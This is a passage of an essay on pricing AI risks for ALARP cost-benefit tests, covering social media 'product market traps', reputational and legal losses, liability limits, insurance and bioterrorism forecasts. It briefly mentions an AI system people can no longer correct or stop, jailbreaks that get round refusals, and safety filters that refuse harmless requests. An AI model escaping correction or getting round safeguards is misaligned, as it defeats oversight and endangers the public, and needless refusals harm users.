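The researchers first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. A computer would set the offer at random, so students gained nothing by exaggerating. The researchers then described a mass deactivation that they would carry out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked how much each student would need to deactivate if all the other participants had been offered money to do the same. Finally, they asked students to choose between leaving things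 as they were and deactivating every participant's account, including their own. Students could demand money for the mass deactivation or give up money to get it.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users needed if others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
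| Amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |

About 90% of users wanted to be paid to quit alone, yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone quit. The reason these users gave most often for staying was fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist.

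The researchers express the difference between the two valuations as

$$\text{value of access} = \text{value of the product's existence} - \text{value of being left out}$$

where all three compare with a world that has no such product, apart from the value of access, which compares using it with being left out. For the average TikTok user, access is worth $55 and existence is worth −$24, so being left out must be worth −$79. Much of the $55 is therefore what a student would pay to escape a harm that TikTok itself creates.

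This can turn a total from a gain into a loss. The TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users. At $55 per user, four weeks of TikTok would be worth about $20,400 to the group. But the users would pay about $8,900 to be rid of it and the non-users about $21,800, so its existence costs the group about $30,700. An analyst using the $55 figure would count a campus-wide restriction as a loss to students, even though they would, on average, pay for it.

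The students did not simply dislike technology. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of respondents in a comparison group would prefer a world without map apps. For TikTok and Instagram the figures were 57% and 58%, counting users and non-users together. Among TikTok users alone it was 33%, well below the 60% who would pay for everyone on campus to quit, so the answer seems to depend a good deal on which question is asked.

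There are other reasons for caution. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the Instagram sample included just 25 non-users. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10, although the average valuation was negative. The researchers never recruited enough students to carry out the mass deactivation, and participants in the Instagram study thought it had only a 45% chance of happening.

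The scales also differed, because students could not offer to pay to quit alone. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers assumed that everyone who wanted no money to quit alone would have paid $210 to do it. The average value of access was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. I think the exact dollar amounts deserve little weight, but the gap between quitting alone and quitting together looks real.

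### Has anyone priced AI's effect on society?

The best-known estimates for AI come from asking users about quitting alone. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 American users in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user needed $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The total rose because the number of users grew, although the average value per user fell slightly.

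A minority of enthusiasts accounts for much of the total value users place on AI. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their total leaves out effects on other people, so a developer can't use it to show that AI benefits society overall. The same limitation applies to estimates of the value of social media to its users. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) found that the average user valued access at from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook.

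Some evidence suggests that AI creates traps of its own. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager. Parents offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. The researchers also told some parents about a study in which students who had used AI later scored nearly 20% worse on a reasoning test without it. This made almost no difference to what parents would pay, so sales figures would not have shown their concern. But 57% of those who read about the study preferred a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

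Individual choices can also add up badly for reasons other than fear of falling behind. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which each person gains by using AI, but the systems deteriorate as they train on their own output. Everyone can end up worse off, depending on how badly the systems deteriorate and how strong the incentive is to work without them. The paper shows how this harm could arise but doesn't put a price on it, and none of these studies price damage to elections or trust.

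### Prices, votes and rights

Many people would object to pricing an election at all. In the 1980s, the philosopher Mark Sagoff illustrated this kind of objection with Disney's earlier plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many of his students said they would enjoy going there, but nearly all of them opposed building it. Sagoff argued that willingness to pay measures what people want as consumers, whereas political questions are about what they think should happen as citizens.

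The TikTok experiment partly addresses this, because its last question asked students to choose for everyone. But it still measured their answers in dollars, so a student with more to spend could have more influence on the result. Voting gives each person an equal say. Rights also protect people from the majority, which can't silence a minority just because it is willing to pay to do so.

The usual reply is that a harm without a price tends to count as zero. The Green Book makes this argument for putting a value on preventing deaths. In the ALARP formula, if a harm is valued at zero, even a safeguard that costs £1 is grossly disproportionate. Officials are supposed to consider unpriced effects alongside priced ones, but HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* records a continued over-emphasis on the ratio of benefits to costs.

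I find this reply convincing for fraud and unemployment, where a rough price is much better than none. It is weaker for elections, because a made-up price could be low enough to justify doing nothing, and would look more respectable than no price. Leaving a harm unpriced also doesn't have to mean valuing it at zero. British officials usually don't price the benefits of national defence. They decide what protection the country needs and compare the costs of providing it. A developer could treat election safeguards the same way, but Parliament or an elections regulator should decide how much protection is enough.

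## What a company's reputational and legal losses say about harm to others

After a serious accident, a company may lose customers, face lawsuits and fall in market value. Research on share prices gives little support for using these losses to price harms that have no market, even though the losses are already in money. Investors react to what the company stands to lose, and harm to other people usually affects the company only if those people can sue. If an AI developer lost £2 billion in market value after someone used its model to attack a hospital, an analyst who took £2 billion as a rough price for the attack would usually leave out the harm to people who could not sue.

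### Reputation is optional

Companies often add reputational losses to their ALARP analyses, but HSE would not require a duty-holder to consider reputation, share price, customer base or market share, according to UKOPA's copy of HSE's draft checklist. HSE accepts there that these matters often influence decisions to invest in safer technology. The CDOIF guideline also excludes business losses, such as higher insurance premiums, from the benefits, but lets operators weigh them separately when deciding whether to invest, as Salado and colleagues note.

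In *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* (2004), the operators' association UKOPA warned HSE that lost business, market share and reputation were sometimes "the dominant factor" in the analysis. One unnamed member had studied how to include these losses and then completely revised its approach to accidents that could kill many people. It had decided that its old method, which resembled HSE's, did not reflect the total risk to the corporation. The new method started near the top of HSE's range for the disproportion factor and became stricter as the consequences got worse.

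It was therefore in that company's own interest to be safer than the regulator asked. But pipeline operators are in an unusual position, because when a pipeline explodes, everyone knows whose it is. After a cyberattack, investigators may never find out which AI model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

### Where a saving goes in the sum

A company that does count such losses has to decide where they belong in the cost-benefit test. HSE's rule is to subtract every benefit unrelated to health and safety from the cost of a measure. In its note to inspectors of hazardous sites, HSE gives the example of lower plant replacement costs and tells inspectors to compare the "net sacrifice" with the reduction in risk. ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), written for staff at Britain's rail regulator, applies the same approach to the compensation that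 the owner of the tracks pays to train companies for delays. A safety measure that prevents delays saves some of that money, so its net cost is lower.

None of these examples is about reputation, but avoiding a loss of customers also saves the company money, so that saving belongs with the others on the cost side. Counting it as a benefit instead can change the result, because the test multiplies benefits by the disproportion factor.

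Suppose an AI developer is considering a £5 million monitoring system. The system would avert harm to other people priced at £300,000. It would also remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a scandal that would cost the company £1 billion in lost business, which is an expected saving of £1 million. (All these figures are invented.) With a disproportion factor of 10, which UKOPA recommends for pipelines, the results are:

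| What the developer does with the £1 million | Ratio of cost to benefit | Most it might have to spend | Must it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 5 ÷ 0.3 = 16.7 | £3 million | No |
| Subtracts it from the cost | (5 − 1) ÷ 0.3 = 13.3 | £4 million | No |
| Adds it to the benefit | 5 ÷ (0.3 + 1) = 3.8 | £13 million | Yes |

The £1 million raises the spending limit by £1 million if it is counted as a saving, and by £10 million if it is counted as a benefit. HSE's draft checklist noted that some duty-holders listed the cost of rebuilding their plant as a benefit, and described this as a possible "bias in favour of safety".

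Applying the disproportion factor to a company's own losses may be harmless at a chemical plant, where an explosion that wrecks the plant is also likely to kill people. It is riskier for an AI developer, because the incidents that embarrass the company can be quite different from those that hurt strangers. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers might prevent a lot of bad publicity and almost no injuries. If the developer multiplied its own lost sales by 10, that filter could look like a better safety measure than a control on dangerous biology. The factor is meant to protect people who bear the risk, so there is no reason to apply it to the company's revenue.

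Subtracting a saving from the cost can still tip a decision. Rushton (2006), in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, a set of slides by an HSE inspector, reproduced a formula that the oil company BP published in 1994:

$$\text{cost per life} = \frac{\text{yearly cost of the measure} - \text{expected losses}}{\text{expected deaths prevented per year}}$$

BP considered a measure worthwhile below $1 million per life and not worthwhile above $10 million, except in extraordinary circumstances. Between those figures, it considered other issues. For example, a measure that cost $3 million a year and prevented 0.2 deaths a year would fail at $15 million per life. If it also spared BP $2 million a year in expected losses, the figure would fall to $5 million, and BP would still consider the measure. BP had revised this approach by 2006. Rushton's slides aptly describe safety measures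 with business benefits as an effective "pseudo-insurance".

If an AI developer counts the sales it loses by delaying a model as a cost, it should also subtract from that cost the sales it would expect to lose after an accident that the delay might prevent, because leaving them out would bias the test against safety.

Compensation to victims can be counted twice. Suppose a safeguard averts £10 million of expected harm to patients, and the developer would have expected to pay those patients £4 million. The safeguard saves the developer £4 million, but that payment would have covered part of the patients' £10 million loss, so including both amounts in full counts £4 million twice. The error favours safety and is small beside a factor of 10, but the analyst should show the £4 million on its own line so that a reader can remove it.

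### How researchers measure a lost reputation

Economists estimate reputational losses with event studies. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the rest of the market, then measure how far the price departs from that pattern in the days around some bad news. The departure is called the abnormal return. Some of it reflects fines and compensation that the company will have to pay, so researchers subtract these and treat what is left as lost reputation:

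$$\text{reputational loss} = \text{fall in market value} - \text{fines} - \text{compensation}$$

The remainder should depend on who the victims are. If a bank sells its customers bad pensions, other customers have a reason to leave, and investors expect lower profits. If the bank helps a drug dealer launder money, its ordinary customers get the same service as before, so they have the same reasons to stay, even if the laundering did more harm.

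Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies accused of breaking American environmental law. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. When that report was of an allegation, the company lost 1.69% of its value on average.

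Investors were therefore paying attention, but legal costs could account for the fall. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, the average company lost 0.62% of its value, while its fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of its value, which leaves no loss to attribute to reputation. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of these cases first reached the press when the company settled, and investors may already have known about them. Without those cases, reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, but that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger fines and damages went with larger falls in the share price, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

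The sample ended before social media and before many investors took an interest in environmental records. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty. Share prices also fell less than in the earlier study. Average legal penalties had risen in money terms but fallen relative to the companies' market value.

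Flammer (2013), which is sometimes cited on the other side, found that American companies' share prices from 1980 to 2009 rose on news of environmentally friendly projects and fell on news of harmful behaviour. This shows that investors care about such news, but not why, since investors who care only about fines would also sell when they hear about a toxic spill.

Fraud against investors gives a very different result. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that companies that had published false accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. The investors misled by the false accounts were also the people who set the share price.

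### Forty cases of British financial misconduct

American cases are hard to measure because the news comes out in pieces over several years, starting with rumours of an investigation and sometimes ending with a lawsuit. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studies British cases, which are easier to measure. Until about 2011, British financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Shareholder lawsuits were very rare, so investors learned almost everything on one day.

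Armour and colleagues began with 341 enforcement cases and kept the 83 that involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then dropped 43 in which news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, or something else might have moved the share price. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases the company had harmed customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for instance by failing to guard against money laundering.

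| Average, as a share of company value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |

Fines and compensation explain only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2.62% fall in share price. That leaves about 2.3 points for reputational loss, or £230 million for a company worth £10 billion. Companies that had harmed third parties paid larger fines on average, but their share prices rose slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant.

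This is probably the best evidence available on the question, but it rests on only 14 cases. The results vary enough that the true average for third-party cases could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 2.6%. Seven of the 14 were failures to report transactions properly, which are more like paperwork errors than disasters. Adding back some of the excluded cases raised the number of third-party cases to 23 and did not change the pattern. The study therefore supports the view that ordinary misconduct against third parties does little damage to a company's reputation, but it can't show what would happen after a mass killing.

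Some large disasters have cost companies a great deal. BP's shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, and by 2018 BP put its total costs at about $65 billion. Most of the victims on shore had never dealt with BP, but American law let them and their governments claim against it. BP's case fits the environmental studies, in which legal costs account for most of the loss.

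Armour and colleagues concluded on the economics site VoxEU that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties, because the market does so little to punish the company in those cases. An ALARP analyst can similarly conclude that a developer's expected loss of reputation is a poor measure of how serious an incident is. By that measure, a leak of customers' emails could rank above an attack that harmed thousands of strangers.

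AI might turn out differently for a few reasons. A company also trades with its employees, and researchers who are hard to replace might leave over harm to strangers. Business customers might worry about being associated with a disaster. On the other hand, customers who learn that a model helped someone break into a hospital's computers also learn that the model is very capable, and some may find that attractive.

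### Share prices after AI incidents

There is little direct evidence about AI. In the best-known case, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after an advert showed its chatbot Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, so the loss does not measure harm. It seems to have reflected investors' worry that Google was falling behind in AI.

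Spillovers between companies can also distort event studies of AI companies. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a note by an economics consultancy, points out that news about one company can move the shares of others. Researchers usually measure abnormal returns against an index that may contain those other companies. Suppose a developer's shares fall 5% after an accident and its rivals' shares rise, pulling the industry index up by 1%. A simple event study would report an abnormal fall of about 6%. If investors instead feared new rules for everyone and the index fell by 4%, the same study would report an abnormal fall of only 1%. An accident serious enough to interest an ALARP analyst would probably affect the whole industry, so understating the loss is the greater concern.

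A developer whose shares aren't publicly traded has no daily share price. Its valuation changes when it raises money, which may be months after the incident and after it has released several new models.

### When the law gives a stranger a claim

Harm to outsiders becomes a loss to the company when a court can make the company pay for it. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 500,000 books at roughly $3,000 each and received final approval in July 2026. As authors, these people were neither Anthropic's staff nor its customers, and without copyright law they would have had little leverage over the company.

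The legal claim also determined which harm Anthropic paid for. In June 2025 the judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The authors could therefore recover money for the piracy but not for income they might lose because readers choose AI-written text instead, which could be the larger loss. A translator who loses clients to the same model has no claim.

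The $3,000 figure also does not measure what an author lost. American copyright law lets courts award between $750 and $150,000 per work without proof of any loss, with the top figure reserved for deliberate infringement. For 500,000 books, the same conduct could lead to an award of anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. A developer should count an expected settlement among its own costs, but the amount depends more on the statute than on the harm.

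Claims for injury would usually depend on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found fault after comparing the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. An AI developer might likewise be liable for leaving out a cheap safeguard that none of its competitors use. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards could help courts decide what care is reasonable, even where no law requires a company to follow them.

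Misuse makes such claims harder, because a criminal's decision comes between the developer and the victim. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to bear responsibility similar to that of a nuclear operator, who remains liable for harm an intruder causes if the plant's security was inadequate. If courts agreed, expected legal losses would follow harm to strangers more closely than reputational losses do, at least for harms that a company can afford to compensate.

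### A company can't lose more than it has

A company with £50 billion in assets can pay for a £1 billion disaster. If it causes a £5 trillion disaster, it goes bankrupt, and its shareholders lose their investment but owe nothing more. Its expected liability is at most

$$p \times \min(H, A)$$

where $p$ is the chance of the disaster, $H$ is the harm and $A$ is the company's assets. Economists describe a company in this position as judgment-proof, because winning a judgment against it would not get the victims their money.

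Suppose a developer with £50 billion in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling a pandemic that kills 2 million people. At HSE's price of £2.264 million per death, the harm is about £4.53 trillion. A safeguard that costs £100 million a year would remove the risk.

| | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the victims | £4.53 trillion | £453 million |
| Most the developer could pay | £50 billion | £5 million |

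The safeguard is worth more than four times its cost, so the developer would have to buy it even under a cost-benefit test with no disproportion factor. But it would save the developer only £5 million a year, so a developer that counted only its own losses would not buy it. The £5 million figure assumes that every victim could prove their case in court. If victims had only a 1 in 5 chance of winning, the expected liability would fall to £1 million a year.

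The gap between the harm and the developer's expected loss widens as the disaster gets larger. If the pandemic killed 20 million people, the harm would be ten times as great, but the developer's expected loss would still be £5 million. Legal losses are therefore least informative about the largest catastrophes, which ALARP analysts most want help pricing.

### Charging for the disaster in advance

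Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way round this in 2024. Courts can't collect after a catastrophe, so Weil would have them collect earlier, when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay compensation, plus punitive damages large enough to cover the expected cost of the catastrophe it risked.

In the pandemic example, the developer could never pay £4.48 trillion of the harm, which is an expected £448 million a year. Suppose the same weakness in its safeguards also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a small outbreak that does £10 million of damage. To make the developer face the full risk, a court would have to add

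$$\frac{£448 \text{ million}}{1/10} = £4.48 \text{ billion}$$

to the £10 million whenever a small outbreak occurred. The developer could afford that, and it would now expect to save about £450 million a year by spending £100 million on the safeguard.

The proposal deals with the right problem, but it would be hard to carry out. Someone would have to estimate the chance of a pandemic for the court, and the damages would be ten times higher at 1 in 10,000 than at 1 in 100,000. The method also needs small accidents that come from the same weakness as the large one. There may be plenty of these for cyberattacks, but an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop might cause none beforehand.

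American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a rule Weil would change. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 448 times. A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by charging developers a fee for the risk, but officials would still have to estimate the same probability.

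Experts surveyed by RAND, an American research organisation, had little confidence in legal measures of any kind. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey of 24 specialists in the United States, who judged 11 categories of law and policy over three rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits and standards among the least promising. They grew more sceptical about feasibility as the survey went on. The survey took place in January and February 2025, so the ratings reflect American politics at the time as well as the merits of each measure.

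### Insurance and liability caps

Insurance could make a developer pay every year for a distant risk. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's accidents has reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and to charge less if they are good. An analyst could then use the premium as an outside estimate of the risk, but only of the part the policy covers.

Insurers have been moving away from this role. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, but they show that insurers are uneasy about the risk. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely all burn down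 at once, but if thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

Developers can buy some insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of it for new kinds of AI risk. That would pay for about 100 deaths at HSE's price, converted at $1.30 to the pound.

Governments faced the same shortage of insurance when nuclear power began. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance it can get. The limit is now about $16 billion, most of which would come from a levy on every reactor operator after an accident. Victims can expect to be paid fairly quickly, but losses above the limit fall on them or on taxpayers unless Congress acts. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of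 the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, nearly 12 times that limit.

Removing the liability cap would not necessarily make operators pay. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, could not meet the claims, and the state took control of the company in 2012.

Kierans and colleagues see the American arrangement as a possible model for AI, in which developers with documented and certified safety practices would have their liability capped. That might persuade developers to accept more scrutiny, but it would also limit what they could expect to pay. A developer with a $16 billion cap would have the same legal reason to prevent a $20 billion disaster as a $2 trillion one. Regulators who offered such a cap would therefore need to base the required safeguards on the harm to victims rather than the developer's own expected losses.

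## Estimating how much risk a safety measure removes

A developer with a perfect price for a pandemic still wouldn't know how much to spend on preventing one. It would also need to know how likely the pandemic is with a safeguard and without it, because the benefit in the ALARP test depends on the difference:

$$\text{benefit} = (p_{\text{without}} - p_{\text{with}}) \times \text{deaths} \times \text{VPF}$$

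HSE's chemical plant example uses an accident probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. AI developers have much weaker evidence for their estimates, and the probability they choose can change the result of the test far more than any dispute about the price of a death.

### Where engineers get their probabilities

Large explosions are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past records, so they calculate it from the smaller failures that would have to coincide. Valves, pumps and gauges fail often enough for companies to keep useful records. Engineers use a fault tree to trace an accident back to its possible causes, and an event tree to trace what could follow from one failure. A 1975 American study of nuclear reactors was the first to use both methods on a large scale (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

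Suppose the gauge on a fuel tank sticks once every 10 years, the overflow alarm fails one time in 100 when it is needed, and one spill in 10 catches fire (all invented figures). The yearly chance of a fire is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

A second alarm, equally reliable, would cut this to 1 in a million if the two alarms failed independently. But if they share a power supply that is down one time in 1,000, the chance falls only to about 1 in 90,000. An engineer who overlooked the shared supply would think the remaining risk was about a tenth of its true size.

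The same approach can work for an AI system with one narrow job. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* examines a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the model classified two of the 64 cracked welds as sound. An analyst can turn that error rate into an expected cost, because the next weld will probably resemble the ones in the test.

### Why AI developers lack the same data

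Fault trees require engineers to list the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this reliably for general-purpose AI, because people use it in many settings and for purposes the developer never considered. Attackers also deliberately look for failures that the developer left off the list.

Records are poor too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the historical data on rare, severe AI risks as sparse or absent, and there is no usable data on loss of control. Cyberattacks have left plenty of records, but the public databases of software flaws usually don't show whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect AI's effect to become harder to measure as more attackers use it, because researchers will have fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

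Even a good record would go out of date quickly, because a frontier developer replaces its models every few months, whereas a refinery may use the same kind of valve for decades.

### Breaking an attack into steps

One substitute uses the logic of a fault tree, with judgements in place of failure rates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. Its model has six inputs, including how many people have the skills, how many of them would try, and how many deaths would follow if the disease spread.

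Righetti considers a future AI that gives many more science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of capable people rises more, about elevenfold, but most of the newly capable are less likely to try than trained biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000.

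This method mainly helps people who disagree find out which step they disagree about. Its weakness is that errors multiply. If each of the six inputs is double its true value, the result is 64 times too high. The inputs may also be linked, like the two alarms. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten possible links between pairs and ten inputs have 45, and that most current models assume there are none.

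Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a similar method in which experts estimate each step after seeing how an AI model performs on relevant tests. Researchers have used it to build nine models of cyberattacks. They have also tried replacing some of the experts with language models, which is cheaper but provides little independent evidence about AI.

### What capability tests can add

Developers already test whether their models can do dangerous things, but the results don't give the probability of harm because they don't measure whether anyone would try to cause harm or would succeed outside the test. Results can also differ widely between tests of what seems to be the same skill.

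According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI can bring people with little training in biology up to expert level or beyond on tasks done at a computer. A trial in a real laboratory found no such effect. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models from the summer of 2025, some with safeguards removed. About five people (6.6%) in the internet-only group finished all three tasks, compared with about four (5.2%) in the AI group. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

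*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 forecasters' predictions of the result. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, more than five times the actual figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%.

The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. They therefore expect a fivefold increase in success to only about double the risk. Using their estimates to convert a test result into a probability is more useful than assuming that risk rises in proportion to skill, but the conversion is still a matter of opinion.

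### A safeguard against biological misuse

To see what such estimates do to an ALARP calculation, start with a guess. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. It averts 100 expected deaths a year:

$$0.001 \times 100{,}000 = 100$$

At £2.5 million per death prevented, roughly the VPF that UKOPA uses for pipelines, the risk reduction is worth £250 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend up to £2.5 billion a year.

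Everything here depends on the 0.1. The best-known attempt to replace it with evidence is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity.

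Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then revised their estimates for hypothetical developments in AI and safety rules. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

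The question about safeguards is the most useful one here. When experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that frontier companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and that companies making DNA to order screened their customers and orders.

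The 0.85-point fall is more than eight times the original guess. But no single developer could claim all of it, because it depends on every frontier company and on the governments that would require the screening.

An invented example shows how much it matters how the risk reduction is divided between measures. In the experts' scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk of 0.3%. Suppose AI safeguards or DNA screening alone would remove two-thirds of that increase. Together they would leave one-ninth of it, or about 0.1 points, which added to the baseline matches the experts' total of 0.4%. The AI safeguards would remove 0.63 points without DNA screening, but only 0.21 if screening were already in place. If one developer accounted for a fifth of the AI risk, and nobody it turned away went elsewhere, its safeguards would remove about 0.04 points with screening in place.

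| Measure | Cut in yearly risk (percentage points) | Expected deaths averted a year | Benefit a year | Spending limit at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guess | 0.1 | 100 | £250 million | £2.5 billion |
| Whole package in the survey | 0.85 | 850 | £2.1 billion | £21 billion |
| All companies' AI safeguards, no DNA screening | 0.63 | 633 | £1.6 billion | £16 billion |
| All companies' AI safeguards, DNA screening in place | 0.21 | 211 | £530 million | £5.3 billion |
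| One developer's safeguards, DNA screening in place | 0.04 | 42 | £106 million | £1.1 billion |

The death toll in the table is a minimum because the survey asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Using Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic that takes off would multiply every benefit by 25.

### How far the forecasters disagree

A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the survey that accompanied the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues again got a median of 0.3%, this time for the chance of an accidental or deliberate outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. But a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more.

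These figures set a ceiling on what a safeguard could be worth, because it can't remove more risk than there is. For someone who puts the risk at 0.005%, eliminating it entirely would avert five expected deaths a year, and the spending limit would be £125 million. At 1%, the limit would be £25 billion.

Of the 65 forecasters who replied again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, so some of the narrowing may have come from people moving towards the group.

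Both figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which experts said 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them when the later group settled on 0.3%. The surveys used different people and slightly different questions, but the gap suggests that analysts should be careful with forecasts about hypothetical situations. People may exaggerate a development's importance when a question draws their attention to it.

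The median can also understate the benefit of a safety measure, because an expected number of deaths is an average, and a few high forecasts can pull the average well above the median. If five equally credible people forecast 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is about 1.3%, which makes the benefit of removing that risk about four times as large. Reporting only the median gives the most worried forecaster almost no influence, which is odd in a test designed to favour safety. But one careless answer can dominate an average, so the analyst should show both.

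### What a misuse filter costs

Costs are easier to estimate because developers can measure them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its filters, which monitor conversations for dangerous content, increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. A version announced the following year added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

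Suppose a developer spends £10 billion a year on computing to answer users' requests. Excluding the staff who build and test the filters, the old filter would cost £2.37 billion a year and the new one £100 million. Assume for simplicity that both would achieve the original guess of a 0.1-point cut. The old filter then costs 9.5 times its benefit and narrowly passes the ALARP test at a factor of 10. The new one costs less than half its benefit, so it would also pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

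Refusals mostly cost users rather than the developer, so their cost belongs in the separate estimate of what the public loses. If users make a billion harmless requests a day and each refusal costs them 5p in time and annoyance, the old filter costs them £69 million a year and the new one £9 million. Some refusals would cost far more than 5p, for instance if a vaccine researcher lost a week's work.

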